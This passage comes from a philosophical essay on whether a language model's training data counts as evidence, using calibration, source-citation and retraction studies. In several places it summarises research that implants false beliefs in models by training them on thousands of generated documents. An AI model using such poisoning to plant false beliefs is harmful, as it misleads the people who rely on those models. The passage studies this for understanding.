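Even then, retaining a fact is not the same as having it as evidence. We credit Kate with knowledge partly because she learned the date and accepted it, and it is disputed whether a model accepts anything. Even if Kate's knowledge makes the date part of her evidence, she still shouldn't stake £100 on it while she thinks she is guessing. Her case gives some support to the claim that a model retains a blocked fact, but much less to the claim that the fact should determine what the model does now.

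### Access for a particular task

Elga and Rayo describe what information a person can access for each purpose, which seems to suit models better than a single verdict on whether they have a fact. The model can access the name of the lighthouse's designer when it continues the article or answers after thinking, but mostly can't when it answers directly. The model's access table could include another row for the reverse question, "What did Edith Ransome design?", but we shouldn't fill it in by assuming that the model will do equally well in both directions.

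Extending their proposal to models is an inference, but a fairly natural one. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo represent a single state of mind by a family of sets of probabilities, each for a different choice condition. As a person's attention shifts, further pieces of obvious logical information become available to her. Thinking may change a model's situation similarly, since each line it writes becomes part of the context for the next. But models don't always draw the obvious conclusions from what they've encoded, as O'Neill and colleagues found with their invented metal.

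Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted capable models' outputs across 16 requests. They put the relevant information in the context for every request, so it was accessible each time. Their finding therefore doesn't count against dividing a model's information in this way. We would expect it if access is uniform for information in the context and uneven for facts in the weights.

Another objection is that the problem may lie in processing, the alternative that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts with Elga and Rayo's approach. The processing view looks closer to the truth for at least some failures, because a model has one set of weights and Palit and colleagues found a shared change in scores that hid facts from direct recall. Even so, the access table can predict when a model will answer correctly.

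The table can't settle who is at fault when the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose a pharmacy turns off a model's thinking to save money, and the model recommends drug A to a customer taking drug B. The table may show that the warning against combining the drugs was inaccessible for that task. If it also shows that the model would have recalled the warning in 7 of 8 answers with thinking on, the pharmacy should have tested both settings before relying on the cheaper one.

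## Whether training data is like forgotten evidence

A language model trained on the article about drugs A and B may generate a warning that the drugs are dangerous together but be unable to identify the article. Similarly, Sally still believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten the newspaper report that convinced her. Many philosophers think her belief is still justified. If the comparison holds, the documents behind the model's warning might still support it. But Sally read the report, understood it and accepted what it said, and it isn't obvious that a network does anything comparable with a document during training.

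### Whether models can name their sources

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between knowing an answer and knowing its source. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy, but 0.0% of its citations named the right paper. The scoring was strict, accepting only one paper per question, and outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI trained the model on those papers. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, 23.0% of its citations were correct, but there the right title is often just the name of the person or thing in question.

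They also trained smaller models to cite. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 2.4 on the scientific questions when each document's title was added at the end of its text. Training it on generated examples that linked titles to facts and facts to titles raised this score to 32.6. In another test, a model trained repeatedly on invented documents and their titles could name the title of a complete document 74.6% of the time. Given only a question and its own answer, it named the right title 6.0% of the time. Training had encoded which title went with which document, but the model could seldom use this to identify where an answer came from. The source of an answer was therefore often more like a fact that is stored but not recalled than like Sally's newspaper, which she has lost altogether.

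A model can also repeat a citation from a document without being able to identify the document. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on thousands of generated documents asserting a false claim. One model learned the claim that traders unconsciously favor prices in certain mathematical ratios, and it cited 2018 research by a Dr. Elena Marconi. The documents presumably supplied her name, because a model given the false claim in its prompt cited her too. Sally might similarly remember a nutritionist's name but not the newspaper that quoted her.

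Models can identify a source much more easily when it is in the context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), when an unmodified Qwen model went along with false facts in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source.

Researchers cannot yet determine where in its training data a model learned something, which *NanoKnow* (2026) describes as an open research question. They also cannot reliably tell whether an output draws on the weights or the context, though this is a simpler task. The method in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) scored 0.84–0.97 on one collection of texts and 0.48–0.55 on another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

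### Whether a network has its training documents as evidence

While a network trains on the article, the article is in its context. Someone who holds the narrow view could therefore grant that the network briefly has the article as evidence. But no step in training corresponds to accepting or rejecting what the article claims.

With the usual measure of error, training raises the score of the word that actually comes next in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that word. If the network gave "dangerous" a probability of 0.10, the push is 0.90, and if it gave 0.60, the push is 0.40. A surprising claim therefore has more effect on the network than an expected one, whereas a careful reader might doubt the source of a surprising claim. The network still need not come to treat every hoax as true, because it could learn what tabloids tend to print, as a person can without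 believing any of it.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the apparent quality of a source affects what a model learns. They rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, fictional, or missing. These changes had no strong effect on whether the model later answered in line with the false claim. It mattered more whether the documents were consistent, whether they stated the claim directly, and how plausible the claim was to the original model. Plausibility predicted success fairly well, and less plausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were easier to dislodge. What the weights already encoded therefore gave some resistance to false claims. However, the researchers normally used 40,000 documents for each claim, and source quality might matter more for an article that appears once.

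Some evidence suggests that networks can learn to treat sources differently. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on statements that gave famous people nonsense names. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked statements that always agreed with the rest of the training data about the person, and the other marked statements that never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, where only the tags indicated which to trust. The model later answered questions in line with the new statements more often when they had the reliable tag, by a small but significant margin.

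This is the closest thing in these experiments to weighing evidence, since a document's effect depended on its source's track record. But when the researchers asked directly who a nonsense name referred to, the model did better with statements whose tag it had never seen before than with those that had the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this result, which makes it harder to say that the model had learned whom to trust.

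People may not weigh everything they read either. If Mandelbaum is right that people at first believe whatever they are told, Sally stored the claim about broccoli before she assessed it. She could still have rejected it later while remembering where it came from, whereas training usually moves straight from one document to the next. It seems best to say that the article changed the network, and that the network had it as evidence only in the weak sense that the text was briefly in its context.

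This affects whether a model can remember the warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "epistemic theory" of memory, on which remembering a proposition requires knowing it. In stronger versions, the person must also have known it earlier, and her earlier knowledge must help explain why she knows it now. If the network never knew that the drugs were dangerous together, then on these versions a model that reproduces the warning isn't remembering it.

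### What each theory would require

Preservationists can treat the model like Sally only if training left it with a justified belief. Goldman's reliabilism can explain how training might do this without requiring the network to have weighed the article. But it needs a trustworthy process of learning as well as of retention. Suppose that 70% of the claims training encodes about some topic are true, and that the model later reproduces 97% of the true ones correctly. If no errors correct themselves by accident, the share of its claims that are true is

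0.97 × 0.70 ≈ 0.68.

Reliable memory can't make up for unreliable learning. Slocum and colleagues showed that models can learn falsehoods when the training documents consistently support them, though a reliabilist can fairly reply that most topics don't attract thousands of documents written to deceive. A harder problem is deciding which process to assess. Sally's belief came from one newspaper, but a medical journal and a tabloid may both have contributed to a model's answer. The process might be reliable for drug interactions and unreliable for diets, and it is not clear how finely a reliabilist should divide the topics.

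Conservatism says that we are justified in keeping a belief we already have if we have no reason to give it up. The weights are largely random at the start of training, so the network has no belief to keep, and conservatism can't explain why it was reasonable for the network to take in the warning. Conservatism could apply later if the finished model believes the warning. But if a company copies the weights to another machine, the copy is like Vic, the man a demon created at noon with a full set of beliefs. Conservatism doesn't justify the copy's beliefs in its first moment unless we treat the copy as a continuation of the original.

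On another time-slice account, Sally has reading habits that led her to good evidence and would do so again. Developers choose what a model trains on, so a model has no comparable habits unless it can search for sources itself.

### Confidence as a substitute for recollection

On the remaining theory, Sally's belief is justified because she now seems to remember the claim about broccoli. If seeming to remember has to be a conscious experience, the theory applies to models only if they have conscious experiences. A theorist who requires only a present state that supports the claim might count a model's confidence as such a state. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signs of confidence: the probabilities a model gives to words, the confidence it states, and behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can do well on one of these and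 badly on another.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 70 of 100 answers to a question were versions of "Paris", they counted the model as 70% confident in Paris. By this measure, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated.

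Their explanation is that poor calibration leaves an easy improvement for training to make. Suppose a network gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.7, and such answers are right only 60% of the time. Its average error is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the error to about 0.673. Training should produce this correction if the network can easily predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning each broke this calibration. Chatbots commonly have both, so the result gives little reason to trust the confidence of the models most people use.

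The confidence that models state is often less reliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3–9 billion weights, trained to follow instructions, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A more useful signal may exist inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy in one direction of their internal states and their stated confidence in another. The two directions were nearly at right angles (the cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04). A mentalist might count the internal signal as support for the model's claim, but an accessibilist would object that the model seems unable to use it when stating its confidence.

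Good calibration wouldn't be enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could achieve zero calibration error by always stating its overall accuracy. A model that is right about 70 of 100 claims and is 70% confident in each has told us nothing about the warning in particular. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the truth (1 or 0), can detect this. For this model it is

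0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Another model might also be right 70% of the time but give 75% of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 25% a confidence of 0.1. If it is equally well calibrated, its Brier score is 0.09, and lower is better. Large models do not reliably do well on this measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most accurate of 15 leading models was not the best calibrated, and that several scored worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the method of measurement can change whether stated confidence or word probabilities look better, even for the same answers, so comparisons between the two need care.

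Feldman and Conee don't require a recollection to be reliable, so they could accept poorly calibrated confidence. They would have more trouble with the difference between confidence and recollection. Sally's recollection presents the claim as something she already knew. A model's probability of 0.9 may support the warning whether it comes from the article, an inference about how the drugs work, or a guess based on similar drugs, but it doesn't by itself present the warning as something the model learned before.

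### A retracted study

Suppose a study reports that drug C relieves headaches faster than drug D, and the journal later retracts it because someone fabricated the data. Let the reasonable probability that C is faster be 0.30 before reading the study, 0.85 after reading it and 0.30 again after learning of the retraction. Three models could all recommend C with equal confidence:

- Model X encoded the finding but never the retraction.
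- Model Y encoded both, but recalls only the finding when a user asks about headaches.
- Model Z encoded both, and later training erased the retraction.

Only Z has strictly forgotten a defeater, and only if it once had the retraction as evidence. Feldman and McGrath would let Z keep 0.85, since they think a forgotten reason for doubt no longer counts. Senor and Jackson would not let forgetting improve Z's position.

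If the retraction notice was not in X's training data, X resembles Tamron, who had no sign that her meteorologist was a crank. If the notice was in the data but left no trace, X is more like Kornblith's physicist, who never noticed his colleague's objection. Feldman and Conee's defense of the physicist implies that X may also keep 0.85, and that its developers have a reason to improve the training.

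Model Y is like the man who can't recall that Mick Stuppagin is an unreliable newscaster. Its probability should be 0.30 on the wide view and 0.85 on the narrow one. On the moderate view, the probability depends on whether considering the two drugs would lead Y to recall the retraction. A user who doesn't know about the retraction can't tell from the recommendation alone whether it came from X, Y or Z.

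Real models often fail to report retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles had attracted a lot of attention and were retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models identified only 29, 25 and 19 of them as retracted. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a small model answers confidently without taking later corrections into account.

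All three of Thelwall's models recognized the same 14 retracted articles. Independent answers would have produced about 0.5 such agreements, so the models had learned something about those retractions. But the reasons they gave were usually wrong, and when they denied a retraction they often explained only that the abstract didn't mention one. Thelwall suggests that models may usually forget retractions, which would make them like Z, or may store them without connecting them to the articles' titles, which would make them like Y. Giving a model the start of a news report about a retraction, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests of encoding, might help distinguish these possibilities.

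A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that an article has not been retracted. The best of the three models denied 82% of the real retractions. On a separate set of sound articles, the models almost never claimed a retraction, so a denial from the best model multiplies the odds of retraction by roughly 0.82. If 5% of the articles a doctor checks have been retracted, that denial lowers the probability of retraction for a given article only from 5% to about 4%.

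### Weights as prior probabilities

The comparison with Sally may be misguided. One can treat training as setting a model's prior probabilities, the ones it has before a conversation begins, and treat only the context as its evidence. Then the model hasn't forgotten any evidence, because it had none before the conversation. Conditionalization can still be the rule for using new information.

With the drug values used throughout, the choice of description needn't change the recommendation. Suppose training on the article has raised the model's probability of danger from 0.02 to 0.90. Drug A is then worth −89 and the alternative is worth 6, so the model should recommend the alternative whether we call 0.90 a prior or a conclusion from past evidence.

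Suppose a user pastes the same article into the context. If the weights already reflect the article as past evidence, the probability of danger should stay at 0.90. If the model treats the article as new evidence, it makes the same mistake as a doctor who rereads it without recognizing it, and its odds of danger rise from 9 to 1 to 3,969 to 1. Suppose the context also contains a large trial that found no danger and divides the odds by 300. If the article is counted once, the odds fall to 0.03, a probability of about 0.029, and drug A is worth about 6.8, so the model should recommend it. If the article is counted twice, the probability is about 0.93 and drug A is worth about −92, so the model should recommend the alternative.

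Calling the weights a prior also changes how we can criticize them. An evidentialist can criticize a belief for not fitting the model's evidence, but a prior can be bad without conflicting with any evidence the model has. A model trained mostly on hoaxes could conditionalize perfectly and still give terrible advice. To criticize its prior, we would need another standard, such as calibration or Hedden's uniquely rational prior.

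The model is at 0.90 rather than 0.02 only because of the article, and Bayesians routinely use yesterday's conclusion as today's prior. One might therefore object that the model's prior already reflects evidence. This is a good reason not to count the article twice, but it doesn't show that the model ever had the article as evidence. An animal born with a fear of snakes may benefit from what happened to its ancestors, but their encounters with snakes are not part of its evidence.

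Some training also changes a model's probabilities without supplying evidence about the relevant facts. Yang and colleagues, for example, used reinforcement learning to improve models' recall of facts that the training didn't cover. A Bayesian shouldn't become more confident about who designed a lighthouse just because she has been rewarded for answering questions about kings. If a model's probability of giving an answer is its prior, the prior improved without relevant evidence. A more natural explanation is that training made encoded answers easier to produce, which suggests that the probability of an answer is a poor measure of any prior in the weights.

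Thinking creates a further problem for the view that only the context supplies evidence. Suppose a model writes "A and B are dangerous together" while thinking. The sentence is now in the context, but it came from the weights, so treating it as independent evidence would count the warning twice. The prior view therefore has to exclude what the model has written from the evidence, or at least discount whatever the weights had already taken into account. Under such a rule, recalling the warning gives the model no new evidence, though it may still correct a wrong recommendation.
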